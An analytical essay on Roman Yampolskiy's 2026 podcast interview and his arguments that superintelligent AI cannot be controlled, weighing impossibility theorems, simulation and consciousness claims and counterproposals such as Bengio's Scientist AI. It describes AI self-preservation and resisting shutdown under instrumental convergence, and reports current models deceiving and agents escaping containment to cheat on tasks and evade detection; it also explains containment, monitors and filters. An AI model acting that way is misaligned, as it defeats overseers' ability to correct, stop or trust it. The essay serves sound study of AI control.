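# Roman Yampolskiy on Theories of Everything: can a superintelligent AI be controlled?

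## What was the interview, and how did Jaimungal frame and press it?

Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville in Kentucky who works on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm. In mid-2026 he gave a two-hour interview to Theories of Everything, a podcast and YouTube channel hosted by Curt Jaimungal. There he made his central claim, that "you cannot indefinitely control something smarter than you." In *We're Simulated. AI Is Conscious. And We Can't Win*, Jaimungal introduced this claim to readers of his newsletter as the strongest thing Yampolskiy believes.

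Control here means people's ability to make an AI produce the outcomes they want and to keep it doing so. Indefinite control would never fail, however long the system ran and however capable it became. Yampolskiy would therefore be right even if people controlled such a system for a century before a single serious failure.

Jaimungal credits Yampolskiy with popularising the term "AI safety" and says he has since turned to proving the specific ways in which control fails. Yampolskiy's 2024 book is *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*. Jaimungal has a degree in mathematical physics from the University of Toronto. His podcast, Theories of Everything, is described on its page as covering physics, consciousness, AI and God "in a technically rigorous manner", even if it loses listeners because of the detail. In a short profile titled *Curt Jaimungal*, the Boston public broadcaster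 GBH gives the podcast's subscriber count as 500,000 and names Noam Chomsky and Roger Penrose among the guests. The episode before Yampolskiy's was with the logician Harvey Friedman and began with a chapter on how people misread Gödel's incompleteness theorems. That is useful preparation for a guest who rests part of his case on impossibility theorems, which are proofs that no method can solve a problem as defined.

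The audio runs for 121 minutes and came out on 1 June 2026, according to the show notes for Theories of Everything's *We're Simulated. AI Is Conscious. And We Can't Win* (2026). The video was online by 30 May, when the Lifeboat Foundation reposted its description as *AI Is Conscious. We’re Simulated. And We Can’t Win* (2026).

### The ideas the conversation starts from

The first sixteen minutes go to definitions and to two arguments that most of the literature on AI risk takes for granted.

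Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that humans do. A superintelligence would be better than all humans in every intellectual domain. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as predicting protein structures. Yampolskiy objects to general AI. In April he appeared on the British show Triggernometry, and The Singju Post (2026), which published a transcript, summarises him as urging a turn towards narrow AI. In September, on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he called for a permanent ban on general superintelligence and added that he likes technology.

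Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals lead to the same subgoals. The show notes link to an early statement of it, Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*. Suppose an AI's only goal is to design a better battery. It can't design anything once someone has switched it off, so a plan that keeps it running will usually produce a better battery than one interrupted by a shutdown. This gives the AI a reason to avoid shutdown even if nobody programmed it to want to survive. Money, extra computing power and a spare copy on another server would also help. The subgoals would be nearly the same if the AI were trying to design a cancer drug or win a chess title.

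The argument covers only systems that choose plans by their expected results. It describes a tendency rather than a certainty, since a designer could in principle make accepting shutdown part of the goal. Yampolskiy thinks the tendency is already visible. According to The Singju Post's editors, he says that current models show self-preservation and deception. Instrumental convergence predicts this behaviour, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because models may be imitating the many stories in their training data about machines that refuse to be switched off.

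The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the orthogonality thesis in his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*, which is also among the episode's links. The thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go together with more or less any final goal, so being very intelligent doesn't make an agent kind.

In a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent much of his career trying to build AGI, suggested that a superintelligence might well converge on compassionate values even if it "starts off kind of nasty". He then admitted that he had tried to convince himself of this and hadn't yet managed it. Shapira took the admission as at least partial agreement with the orthogonality thesis. That seems fair, but the thesis only concerns what is possible. It rules out a guarantee that a superintelligence will be benevolent and leaves open how likely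 benevolence is, which is what a worried person wants to know.

Together, the two arguments imply that we can't rely on intelligence to give an AI good goals, or on a harmless-sounding goal to make it behave harmlessly. Neither is about whether people could keep control of it anyway.

### How the two hours divide

The published chapter list gives a rough estimate of the time spent on each subject. Chapter titles are an imperfect guide to what Jaimungal and Yampolskiy discussed, and the grouping below is a judgement.

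| Subject | Chapters, with starting times | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Basic ideas about AI risk | Defining General Intelligence (0:00:00); AI Instrumental Convergence (0:05:58); The Orthogonality Thesis (0:11:11); Existential vs. Suffering Risks (0:53:21) | 24 |
| Control and alignment | AI Safety Impossibility Results (0:41:02); AI Alignment Definition Crisis (1:01:20); Limits of Control (1:51:20) | 24 |
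| Simulation | Escaping the Simulation (0:16:15); Principle of Indifference (0:21:45); Religion and Simulation (1:37:35); Digital Physics Evidence (1:46:03) | 25 |
| Consciousness | LLM Internal States (0:33:51); Substrate Independence (1:16:20); Philosophical Zombie Critique (1:22:50) | 21 |
| Other or mixed | Acquired Savant Syndrome (0:27:51); Public Misconceptions (0:47:16); Computational Irreducibility (1:09:28); The Cassandra Paradox (1:29:57) | 27 |

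The subject Yampolskiy is best known for took up about a fifth of the episode, while simulation and consciousness together took up nearly twice as much. After the opening definitions, the two men discussed simulation for eleven minutes, then acquired savant syndrome (unusual talents that appear after a brain injury) and what goes on inside large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Impossibility results came up only after 41 minutes.

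The chapter on existential and suffering risks follows twelve minutes later. Yampolskiy had defined both bluntly two years before, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, saying that in an existential catastrophe everyone is dead and in a suffering catastrophe everyone wishes they were. Next comes alignment, the task of making an AI's goals and conduct fit what people want or value. Yampolskiy considers it under-defined as well as unsolved. "Computational irreducibility" is the physicist Stephen Wolfram's term for processes whose outcome nobody can predict without running every step. The conversation then returns to consciousness, to Cassandra, the prophet whom nobody believed, and to religion and physics. The last ten minutes or so cover the limits of control.

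### The simulation

Jaimungal reports that Yampolskiy thinks we are probably living in a simulation. The title of the chapter on the principle of indifference suggests an argument from numbers, which Bostrom published in 2003 as "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?"

The argument asks what share of all people with experiences like ours are simulated. Let p be the fraction of civilisations at our stage that survive long enough to command enormous computing power. Let q be the fraction of those that choose to simulate their own ancestors, and N the average number of such simulations that each of them runs. If every simulation holds about as many people as the original history did, the simulated share is

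pqN / (pqN + 1).

Even if p and q are small, the simulated share is large when N is large enough. If p and q are both one per cent and N is a million, pqN is 100, and about 99 per cent of people with experiences like ours are simulated. The principle of indifference implies that if you can't tell from your experience which group you belong to, your confidence that you are simulated should equal that share.

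Bostrom himself stops short of that conclusion. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* he explains that the argument establishes only that at least one of three possibilities holds: almost no civilisation reaches the necessary power, almost none of those that reach it run such simulations, or we are almost certainly simulated. He gives the third a "substantial probability" and generally declines to name a figure. To get from there to "probably", Yampolskiy needs reasons to set the first two aside. The first ought to trouble him in particular, since he expects superintelligence to end in catastrophe, and a civilisation that destroys itself runs no simulations. (One way out is to suppose that the surviving AIs run them.)

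The physicist Sean Carroll (2016) raised a different problem in *Maybe We Do Not Live in a Simulation*. Simulated civilisations might run simulations of their own, and those might run more, but each level has less computing power than the one above. The chain must end in worlds too coarse to simulate anybody. If each civilisation above the bottom runs many simulations, most people live at the bottom level, so the same reasoning that suggests we are simulated suggests we should expect to be there. But the simulation argument assumes that civilisations like ours could go on to create simulated people, and those at the bottom can't. Carroll's objection shows that the assumption that we are typical observers, applied consistently, undermines that premise, though it doesn't show that we are unsimulated.

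The principle of indifference applies only where experience gives no clue about whether someone is simulated. If every simulated person saw a green sky, someone looking at a blue one would have no reason to count them, however many there were. The formula rests on the assumption that real simulations would match our experience closely enough.

A direct physical test would be better than counting, and the episode's chapter on digital physics links to a 2012 paper that proposed one. Silas Beane, Zohreh Davoudi and Martin Savage worked out what a universe computed on a cubic grid would look like from the inside. The grid would give space preferred directions, which the most energetic cosmic rays might reveal. Failing to find them would count against a grid coarser than a certain spacing, but not against other sorts of simulation.

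The simulation discussion is partly relevant to control, because Yampolskiy connects the two in a 2023 paper that the show notes also link to. *How to Escape From the Simulation* sets aside whether we are simulated and asks whether intelligent agents in a virtual world could break out of it. It argues that if people can't contain a superintelligence in a virtual environment forever, then escape from such environments is possible, and we might escape with a superintelligence's help. Equally, if escape from our own simulation is impossible, then containment can work. The second claim is more interesting for a critic of Yampolskiy, since it describes a situation in which a mind stays confined permanently. But that situation would show only that whoever built the simulation can confine a mind, and they may be far more capable than anything they simulate.

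### Consciousness

Jaimungal worded the question of AI consciousness carefully, asking whether the models Yampolskiy studies are already conscious "in some thin sense". The show notes link to Yampolskiy's 2017 paper *Detecting Qualia in Natural and Artificial Agents*, which defends a view of this kind and proposes a test for it. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.

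In the test, an experimenter shows an agent a new optical illusion, whose description it can't have come across, and asks what it sees, offering several possible answers. A person who experiences the illusion reports bending lines or moving dots that aren't in the picture. If an artificial agent reliably picks the same answers on new illusions, Yampolskiy concludes that it shares the experience and so has at least rudimentary consciousness. He thinks machines can reach this threshold because some artificial neural networks make human-like errors on illusions. This is a thin sense of consciousness, since the test detects only one kind of experience and doesn't show whether the agent has a self or can suffer.

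The main objection is that a system can behave as if it had an experience without having one. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel devotes a chapter of *AI and Consciousness* to what he calls the mimicry argument. Developers train language models to reproduce the outward signs of human thought. Those signs are good evidence of consciousness in a person, whom nobody built to display them, but much poorer evidence in a system built to copy them, because the copying already explains why they are there. Yampolskiy sensibly insists on new illusions to rule out memorised answers. However, a network trained on images might still make the same mistakes as people because it processes edges and contrasts somewhat as the human eye and brain do, without having any experience. A shared error is evidence of shared processing, but inferring shared feeling from it requires a theory of consciousness, and experts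 don't agree on one. Schwitzgebel says that experts don't know whether AI systems are conscious, and that society won't know either by the time the question becomes pressing, which he thinks could be within five to thirty years.

Yampolskiy's warnings don't depend on whether AI is conscious. Instrumental convergence and orthogonality concern what a system aims at and how well it plans, and both apply equally to a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves exactly as a conscious person does but feels nothing. The failures he listed on The Great Simplification, which were a slip-up, a malevolent user, and a hack, don't require consciousness either. An unconscious system that resists shutdown is as hard to shut down as a conscious one. Consciousness would change what people owe to the system, and perhaps whether switching it off is wrong, but whether they can switch it off is a separate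 problem.

### What Jaimungal was trying to do

Jaimungal opens his note by complaining that almost every interview with Yampolskiy "opens with the apocalypse", and says he wanted to do something different. Judging by the chapter list, he did. No chapter title mentions extinction or catastrophe until minute 53, after the conversation has covered goals, simulations and the insides of language models. But the first quarter of an hour still consists of the standard premises of the argument for catastrophe. Jaimungal mostly changed the order, which gave him a chance to question those premises before anyone drew a frightening conclusion from them.

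Jaimungal also told Yampolskiy at some point that he agreed with his "spirit" but disagreed with his "text". He says they spent the rest of the conversation finding out which of them was the fool ("Probably me"). No transcript of the episode appears to be public, and the free part of the note doesn't include the claim Jaimungal rejected or Yampolskiy's answer.

The show notes present Yampolskiy's views much less sceptically than Jaimungal does. They describe him as someone who has spent "two decades being right about things people wished he wasn't", but don't list the predictions. Even a long list would be only indirect evidence for his main claim, which concerns a superintelligence that nobody has yet built, because a forecaster can be right about the speed of AI progress and wrong about whether control must fail. The notes also say that he isn't there to scare anyone and that his strongest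 argument "isn't a doom scenario", though the title ends with "And We Can't Win".

That title makes stronger claims than Jaimungal's note at every point. "We're Simulated" is based on Yampolskiy's view that we probably are, and "AI Is Conscious" on a question about a minimal sense of the word. The gap is largest in the last part, "we can't win." Yampolskiy says that nobody can control a smarter system forever, which means we can't win only if somebody builds one. He thinks people can still choose not to, which is why he asked for a permanent ban in September.

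## Why does Yampolskiy say a superintelligence cannot be controlled?

Yampolskiy makes his fullest case in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), one of the papers linked in the show notes. He merges dozens of definitions of the control problem into one question: how can humanity stay "safely in control" while benefiting from an intelligence superior to its own? An answer has to provide safety, control and benefit together. Switching off every computer, for example, would keep people safe and in control but provide no benefit.

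Yampolskiy considers only what he takes to be the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a method that could control such a system should also work on easier ones. That makes sense for someone looking for a solution, but a proof that the hardest case has no solution would leave the easier cases open. Yampolskiy leaves them to future work, and concedes that a program that plays tic-tac-toe is already "fully controllable, explainable and safe". The game has fewer than 6,000 legal positions, so a programmer can check the program's move in every one. If he is right, control becomes impossible somewhere between that program and a self-improving superintelligence, but he doesn't say where.

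Yampolskiy also sets a very high standard for safety, writing that where extinction is possible, "there is no such thing as partial safety." This standard makes sense if the yearly risk stays constant, because even a small risk accumulates. If a system has a 0.1 per cent chance of escaping control each year, the chance that people still control it after 1,000 years is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent, and it keeps falling towards zero. But if the risk started at one per cent and halved every year, the total risk over all future time would stay below two per cent. Lasting control is therefore possible without zero risk if the yearly risk shrinks fast enough.

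In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest researchers on AI alignment, wrote that a proof of impossibility would have to rule out an AI that modifies itself many times while its cumulative chance of failure stays low. Yampolskiy doesn't rule this out. On The Great Simplification he compared indefinite control to a "perpetual safety machine", but a conservation law forbids perpetual motion, and nobody has found a similar law for safety. He also ends the 2020 paper by saying that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that there is no partial safety.

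Yudkowsky also warned against declaring the problem impossible before studying it closely. Such a declaration covers every design that anyone could ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yampolskiy quotes this too, and replies that the burden of proof is on those who think control is possible, since nobody has shown that it is. That is a good reason not to build a superintelligence yet. It doesn't establish his conclusion, which is that a controlled superintelligence can't exist. (His abstract is more modest and claims only that people can't "fully" control advanced AI.)

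### Four ways to stop a car

Yampolskiy distinguishes four types of control by what a self-driving car would do when its passenger says "Please stop the car!"

| Type | What the car does | Gain in safety | Loss of command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway | None | None |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder | Avoids a collision | The passenger no longer chooses when and where to stop |
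| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a restroom and drives to the next rest stop | Avoids harm from a badly worded order | The car decides what the order meant |
| Delegated | Drives to the gym without waiting for an order, because it thinks the passenger needs a workout | Protects the passenger from their own bad choices, if the car judges well | Total |

On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Yampolskiy compared direct orders to the wishes in a genie story, where someone asks for everything to turn to gold and gets exactly that. A self-driving car that uses more judgement in following orders avoids this kind of accident, but takes more decisions away from the passenger. He concludes that "Humanity is either protected or respected, but not both."

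The trade-off is real, but the conclusion is too strong. Suppose the car normally uses its own judgement but stops immediately if the passenger insists. The passenger has given up many small decisions but kept the final say, which is how Yampolskiy himself describes control later in the paper. People can delegate decisions and stay in control as long as they can take those decisions back. The hard question is whether they could do so with a superintelligence. Instrumental convergence is a reason to doubt it, but the car example doesn't strengthen that reason.

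In discussing delegated control, Yampolskiy mainly argues against Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. He objects that the people with those improved wishes would no longer be us, so the AI would be serving somebody else. I think that is a serious objection to that particular proposal.

 

He adds that an ideal adviser whose values matched ours wouldn't be very useful, so a useful one must have different values and conflict with us. Here he confuses values with knowledge. A ship's navigator can share all the captain's goals and still be useful, because she knows where the rocks are.

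Other researchers would rather build a system that pursues good outcomes than try to control one that doesn't. Yampolskiy quotes Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, who argue that making an AI more intelligent poses no threat if it strives only to help people achieve their goals. He also quotes Stuart Russell, who says "we would be toast" if people had to control a machine that somebody handed to them, but that they can design the machine themselves.

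Yampolskiy gives two answers. The first is that babies get far more capable adults to look after them but aren't in control. That is true, and it means that even a superintelligence that treated everyone well would be uncontrolled in his sense. The second is an estimate of who will build the first AGI. A leading machine-learning conference might draw 10,000 people and its safety workshop 100. Even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as the rest, he reckons, the first AGI would have only about a 9 per cent chance of having been designed with safety in mind from the start. The estimate treats the builder as a random draw from the conference. Even an accurate forecast of what people will build wouldn't show that a safe design is impossible.

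### The order to disobey

Yampolskiy offers a short proof against explicit control, in which a person gives the AI the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has carried out the order. Either way it fails to follow orders. The argument resembles the liar paradox, "This sentence is false."

It proves that no agent can obey every sentence that has the form of an order. Perfect obedience requires every order to have a set of actions that count as carrying it out. This order has no such set, because an action would carry it out only if it didn't carry it out. The proof doesn't depend on intelligence, so it applies equally to a human servant or a tic-tac-toe program that accepts typed commands. A system can also easily reject contradictory orders as errors and obey the rest, so people would lose only the ability to give meaningless commands.

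Yampolskiy argues that implicit and aligned control lie between the two extremes and trade safety against control without guaranteeing either. But a compromise can avoid the faults of both extremes, as a shower can be comfortable between scalding and freezing. His argument succeeds only because he demands 100 per cent certainty of both safety and control, and no machine meets that standard.

### Which values, and who enforces them?

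According to the show notes, as reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, Yampolskiy's complaint about alignment is that people don't agree on values, couldn't formalise them if they did, and have no way to enforce them on something smarter than its creators.

On agreement, the 2020 paper cites a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Take at least three options and a finite group of two or more voters, each of whom ranks all the options. Arrow proved that no rule can always combine their rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting four conditions:

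- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- No single voter always decides the result.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe must decide whether an AI should put freedom, safety or equality first. Ana ranks them in that order. Ben prefers safety, then equality, then freedom, and Chloe prefers equality, then freedom, then safety. Two of the three prefer freedom to safety, two prefer safety to equality, and two prefer equality to freedom, so whichever value the AI puts first, a majority would prefer another.

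A points system, with two points for a first place and one for a second, gives every option three points. If Ben swaps his bottom two, freedom rises to four points and safety stays at three, so freedom beats safety even though nobody has changed how they rank those two. This breaks the third condition. Arrow's theorem shows that every other rule breaks one of the conditions or sometimes fails to give a consistent ranking.

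People can relax several of these requirements. The first is stronger than necessary if opinions lie along a single line, say from light to strict regulation, and everyone prefers options closer to their own favourite. Majority voting by an odd number of people then gives a consistent ranking. They can drop the third if voters can show how strongly they feel. If scores meant the same thing for every voter, a rule could add them up, although voters might exaggerate. A group can also do without a common ranking. Yampolskiy suggested this in his 2019 paper *Personal Universes*, which proposes giving each person a simulated world that follows their own values.

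The theorem also has little bearing on the outcome Yampolskiy fears most. Even if people disagree about which future is best, nearly everyone ranks human extinction last, so it would lose a majority vote against any alternative.

Formalising values is harder. Yampolskiy quotes a definition by Gordon Worley, in which an AI is aligned with a human if, for any two outcomes x and y,

U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) implies U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y).

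Here U_H and U_A are the values that the human and the AI place on an outcome. Whenever the human likes y at least as much as x, the AI must too. This condition assumes that the human's preferences are consistent enough to put on a scale. An AI that is indifferent to everything also counts as aligned, because it never ranks two outcomes in the wrong order, even though it has no reason to help anybody.

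An AI might instead learn values by watching people, but Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't reveal them. Someone who loses at chess may want to win but play badly, or may want to lose and be good at it. To tell these apart, the AI needs an assumption about how people fall short of their goals, which it can't learn just by watching them. People make such assumptions whenever they interpret one another, and designers can build them into an AI, but they could choose the wrong ones.

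Yampolskiy regards enforcement measures such as boxes, tripwires and off switches as temporary at best. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, whom he cites, described conditions in which an AI would have an incentive to leave its off switch alone. Suppose a robot's goal is whatever its user wants, and it estimates that an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the user and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the user knows which case is true and can stop the robot, the bad case is worth 0 instead of −10, so the robot does better by keeping the switch, with an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6.

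That incentive disappears if the robot becomes certain of the user's wishes, and weakens if the user makes mistakes. Yampolskiy also quotes the limitation that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. The example shows that enforcement doesn't have to involve overpowering an unwilling machine, but nobody has shown that the incentive would persist in a superintelligence.

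### The problem of the successor

Yampolskiy argues that whatever controls a superintelligence must be at least as smart as it is. People would then need a controlled super-superintelligence before they could build a controlled superintelligence, and so on without end. A superintelligence that builds a smarter successor faces the same problem as its makers, because it becomes the less intelligent party. To support this, Yampolskiy quotes the economist Joshua Gans, who argues that any trouble people have controlling an AI will also affect an AI that switches on another one.

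Gans himself draws a much more hopeful conclusion in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He imagines an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, in an economy where the strong can take from the weak. The AI starts with no power to seize anything, and it can improve itself only by switching on other, specialised AIs. An AI that specialised in gaining power would become stronger than the paperclip AI and use all the resources to gain more power, leaving none for paperclips, so the paperclip AI never switches it on. It does switch on research AIs, which can't seize its resources. It gets those resources by trade, and humans end up no worse off.

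Gans writes in *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* (2017), a plain-language version on Digitopoly, that if the control problem is fundamental, "we are all in it together". Law professor Peter Salib similarly argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2023) that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to, since improved versions would threaten the originals.

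Gans's reassuring result depends on its assumptions. He accepts that the takeover would be possible again if an AI could improve itself directly and stay committed to its original goal. His result also limits only what AIs would switch on, and a person could build the power-seeking AI directly. Vincent Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes AI companies starting to pursue self-improvement.

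Still, the regress is a problem for Yampolskiy. If a superintelligence can make a smarter successor keep its goals, then a less intelligent agent can control a more intelligent one, even if humans never learn how. If it can't, it has a reason not to begin the self-improvement that defines his worst case, though it might already be dangerous enough without it. Researchers don't know which is true. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists conditional results on goal preservation for idealised agents, but treats the question as open for systems built on language models.

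Some people at AI companies hope to hand alignment research over to AI. Conitzer thinks fully automating it is close to a contradiction in terms, because creating the AI that takes over the research would itself be alignment work, the last that people did. If they got it wrong, they couldn't rely on the AI to fix the mistake. He considers automation better than nothing if AI self-improvement goes ahead anyway, but calls relying on it a "Hail Mary" approach.

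### A predictor without goals

In the 2020 paper, Yampolskiy quotes the computer scientist Richard Lipton, who advises that when a proof shows one kind of method can't solve a problem, people should look carefully at other kinds. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on AI, is trying something similar. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced *Scientist AI*, a powerful system that would explain and predict but not pursue goals. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, has received C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

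Its central component, the Predictor, estimates how likely statements are to be true. Its training data distinguish a claim from the fact that someone made it. If a manufacturer calls a product safe, the Predictor learns that the manufacturer said so and estimates separately whether the product is safe. It also isn't rewarded for the effects of its answers, because it might then learn to make self-fulfilling predictions, such as forecasting a bank run. *AI Safety* (2026) gives an example of how the system could supervise another AI. When an AI agent proposes installing a software patch, the Predictor forecasts the consequences, and a separate layer checks the forecast against safety thresholds before allowing the installation.

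If this worked, it would stop Yampolskiy's regress. The Predictor could be as intelligent as the agent it supervised without needing an even smarter supervisor, because it wouldn't be trying to achieve anything. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that such a system might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie. He also argued that predictors with goals make up an exponentially small share of all possible predictors, so one is unlikely to appear by accident. That argument needs support, since training doesn't pick predictors at random and might favour a rare kind. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) offer some in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, where they argue formally that the constraints that make the Predictor accurate also penalise coordinated deception.

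Critics cited by 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Bengio in April 2026, doubt that the method would be so sound in practice and fear that it will arrive too late to matter. Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already told Yampolskiy that building "tools, not agents" either wouldn't work or would run into the same kinds of hazards. That could happen if someone repeatedly asked the Predictor which action was most likely to achieve a goal and had a program carry out its answers. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't prevent people from making the Predictor part of an agent, and Bengio told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could do harm "in the wrong hands". His design could therefore be a counterexample to the claim that every superhuman AI is uncontrollable, but it wouldn't stop people from building an uncontrollable one.

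The behavior of current agents makes Yampolskiy's concern more urgent. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio described recent incidents in which agents broke out of containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. Developers can't yet oversee their own systems reliably. The incidents fit Yampolskiy's prediction that failures would become more frequent and more serious as AI became more capable.

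The incidents can't settle Yampolskiy's claim about superintelligence, though. They show that particular safeguards failed on particular agents, and a different design might still work. A perfect record wouldn't settle it either, since safeguards that hold a weaker system may fail against one clever enough to find their flaws. Yampolskiy goes further and says that if a security system hasn't failed yet, "just wait longer." No run of successes could count against that, so he needs a proof.

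## Do the impossibility theorems prove it?

The show notes link to a paper that collects the candidates for such a proof. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list more than 40 results from logic, economics, physics and computer science, and sort them by what makes each task impossible:

- **Deduction:** no finite set of rules settles every question of a certain kind. Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop belongs here.
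- **Indistinguishability:** different causes produce the same data, so more data can't separate them. This is why behaviour alone doesn't reveal what someone prefers.
- **Induction:** a limited number of observations fits many possible rules. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, all learning methods do equally well on average over every possible problem, so a method can beat the others only by assuming something about the problems it will meet.
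- **Tradeoffs:** nobody can have several desirable properties at once, as in Arrow's theorem on voting.
- **Intractability:** a solution exists but takes more time or memory than anyone has. For some tasks that a deep neural network handles cheaply, a shallow one would have to be far larger.

Brcic and Yampolskiy also grade each result as proven, not proven, or proven but not rigorously. These are their grades for the claims closest to controlling an AI:

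| Claim | Grade | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Unverifiability: no method can verify every program, proof or agent | Proven | None |
| Uncontainability: nobody can always recognise in advance that a superintelligence will do harm | Proven | None |
| Unpredictability: nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a superhuman AI will do | Proven, not rigorously | Depends on the definition of "superhuman" |
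| Uncontrollability: humanity can't stay safely in control of a superior intelligence | Proven, not rigorously | "Under degenerate conditions" |
| Unexplainability: some decisions have no explanation that is both fully accurate and comprehensible | Not proven | Treats an explanation as a mathematical proof |
| Incomprehensibility: no human can completely understand a fully accurate explanation of some decisions | Not proven | Same assumption; a separate result with its own definition of comprehension is proven |

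The "degenerate conditions" are paradoxical orders such as "Disobey!" Brcic and Yampolskiy accept that this proof would even rule out self-control. The proof also covers only explicit control, and they leave the other three types open.

They conclude that the deductive results rule out "100% guarantees of security", partly because nobody knows the axioms of the physical world. But they write that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable", and ask how much would be enough. This conclusion is much weaker than Yampolskiy's main claim, unless only certainty counts as control.

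### From halting to harm

Unverifiability and uncontainability, the two claims in the table with a clean grade, both go back to Turing's work on halting in the 1930s. A program halts if it eventually finishes, and it can be hard to tell whether one will. For example, a program could check the even numbers above 2 in order and stop at the first that isn't the sum of two primes. It would halt only if Goldbach's conjecture, which says there is no such number, is false.

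Turing proved that no single program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. Suppose such a checker existed. A programmer could then write a contrary program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the result. If the checker outputs "halts", the contrary program loops forever, and if the checker outputs "loops forever", the contrary program halts. The checker is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

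Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, extended this result from halting to harm. (A journal version appeared in 2021.) Their argument has six steps:

1. Suppose a checker could determine, for every program and input, whether running it would ever harm people.
2. Choose any computation, such as the Goldbach search. Run in isolation, it can't hurt anybody.
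3. Write a new program that runs this computation and, if it finishes, carries out a fixed harmful action.
4. The new program does harm exactly when the computation halts.
5. Give the new program to the harm checker. Its answer also settles whether the computation halts.
6. This would work for every computation, which Turing showed to be impossible. So there is no such harm checker.

The proof is valid, and it doesn't depend on what counts as harm. Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalizes the result. It covers any property that concerns what programs do rather than how their code is written, and that some programs have and others lack. No program can decide, for every program, whether that program has the property. A checker can measure the length of any program's code, because length is a property of the text, but it can't always determine whether a program accepts exactly one password or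 whether an AI's outputs will always be acceptable.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from all programs to a superintelligence by assuming that the superintelligence could run any program on any input and has at least one harmful action available. Deciding in every possible situation whether it will do harm is then as hard as the halting problem. But people can prove some things about a machine that runs any program. A web browser runs whatever code a page contains, and no checker can determine in every case whether that code will halt. If the browser provides no command for deleting files and has no bugs that would let code delete them, the code can't delete a file.

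A superintelligence could do harm through an ordinary conversation, so there might be no single command to remove. This is a serious problem, but it comes from how hard it is to define harm and has little to do with halting.

### What the theorem leaves open

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard such questions are with busy beavers, the simple machines that write the most symbols before halting for a given number of internal states. In 2016, they reported that about 40 five-state machines were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the last of them with a computer-checked proof. The record-holder from 1989, which halts after 47,176,870 steps, turned out to be the five-state busy beaver. No program can determine whether a machine halts for machines of every size, but people have now done so for every machine with five states. Even for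 machines this small, it took them 35 years from the discovery of the record-holder.

A checker can also be useful without deciding every case, because people could refuse to run anything it fails to prove safe. The Linux operating system already does something similar with small programs that users want to run inside its core. Undecidability then means the checker will reject some harmless programs, which makes it less useful but no less safe. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that more computing power wouldn't solve this, since the limit comes from how much information the checker's rules contain. Designers can partly avoid the problem by writing a program and its safety proof together.

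Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) reply in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that although nobody can check an arbitrary AI, engineers can start with components they have proved to behave well and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar operations, so it always halts. In principle, someone could test it on every input, but a network that takes black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels has 2^784 possible inputs, or about 10^236, which is far too many to test.

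Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter, a second program that judges each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. The guarantee holds for any model that halts, however intelligent. It can fail when engineers run the model in a loop to make an agent, because the loop might never end. To prevent this, they suggest either stopping the agent after a fixed number of steps or adding a penalty for running time that eventually exceeds any possible reward.

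They say this makes alignment decidable but doesn't make the system aligned, and that the main difficulty is defining the judge. A judge for a superintelligence might have to spot a hidden flaw in a million lines of code. The agent could also do a lot of harm before the counter ran out, or start another program without one.

Alfonseca and colleagues rejected restricted designs, arguing that a superintelligence must be unrestricted to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. This is a prediction about usefulness that no theorem supports. Yampolskiy disagrees with it, since he thinks that narrow AI can cure diseases and that people can get all the benefits of superintelligence from earlier technology.

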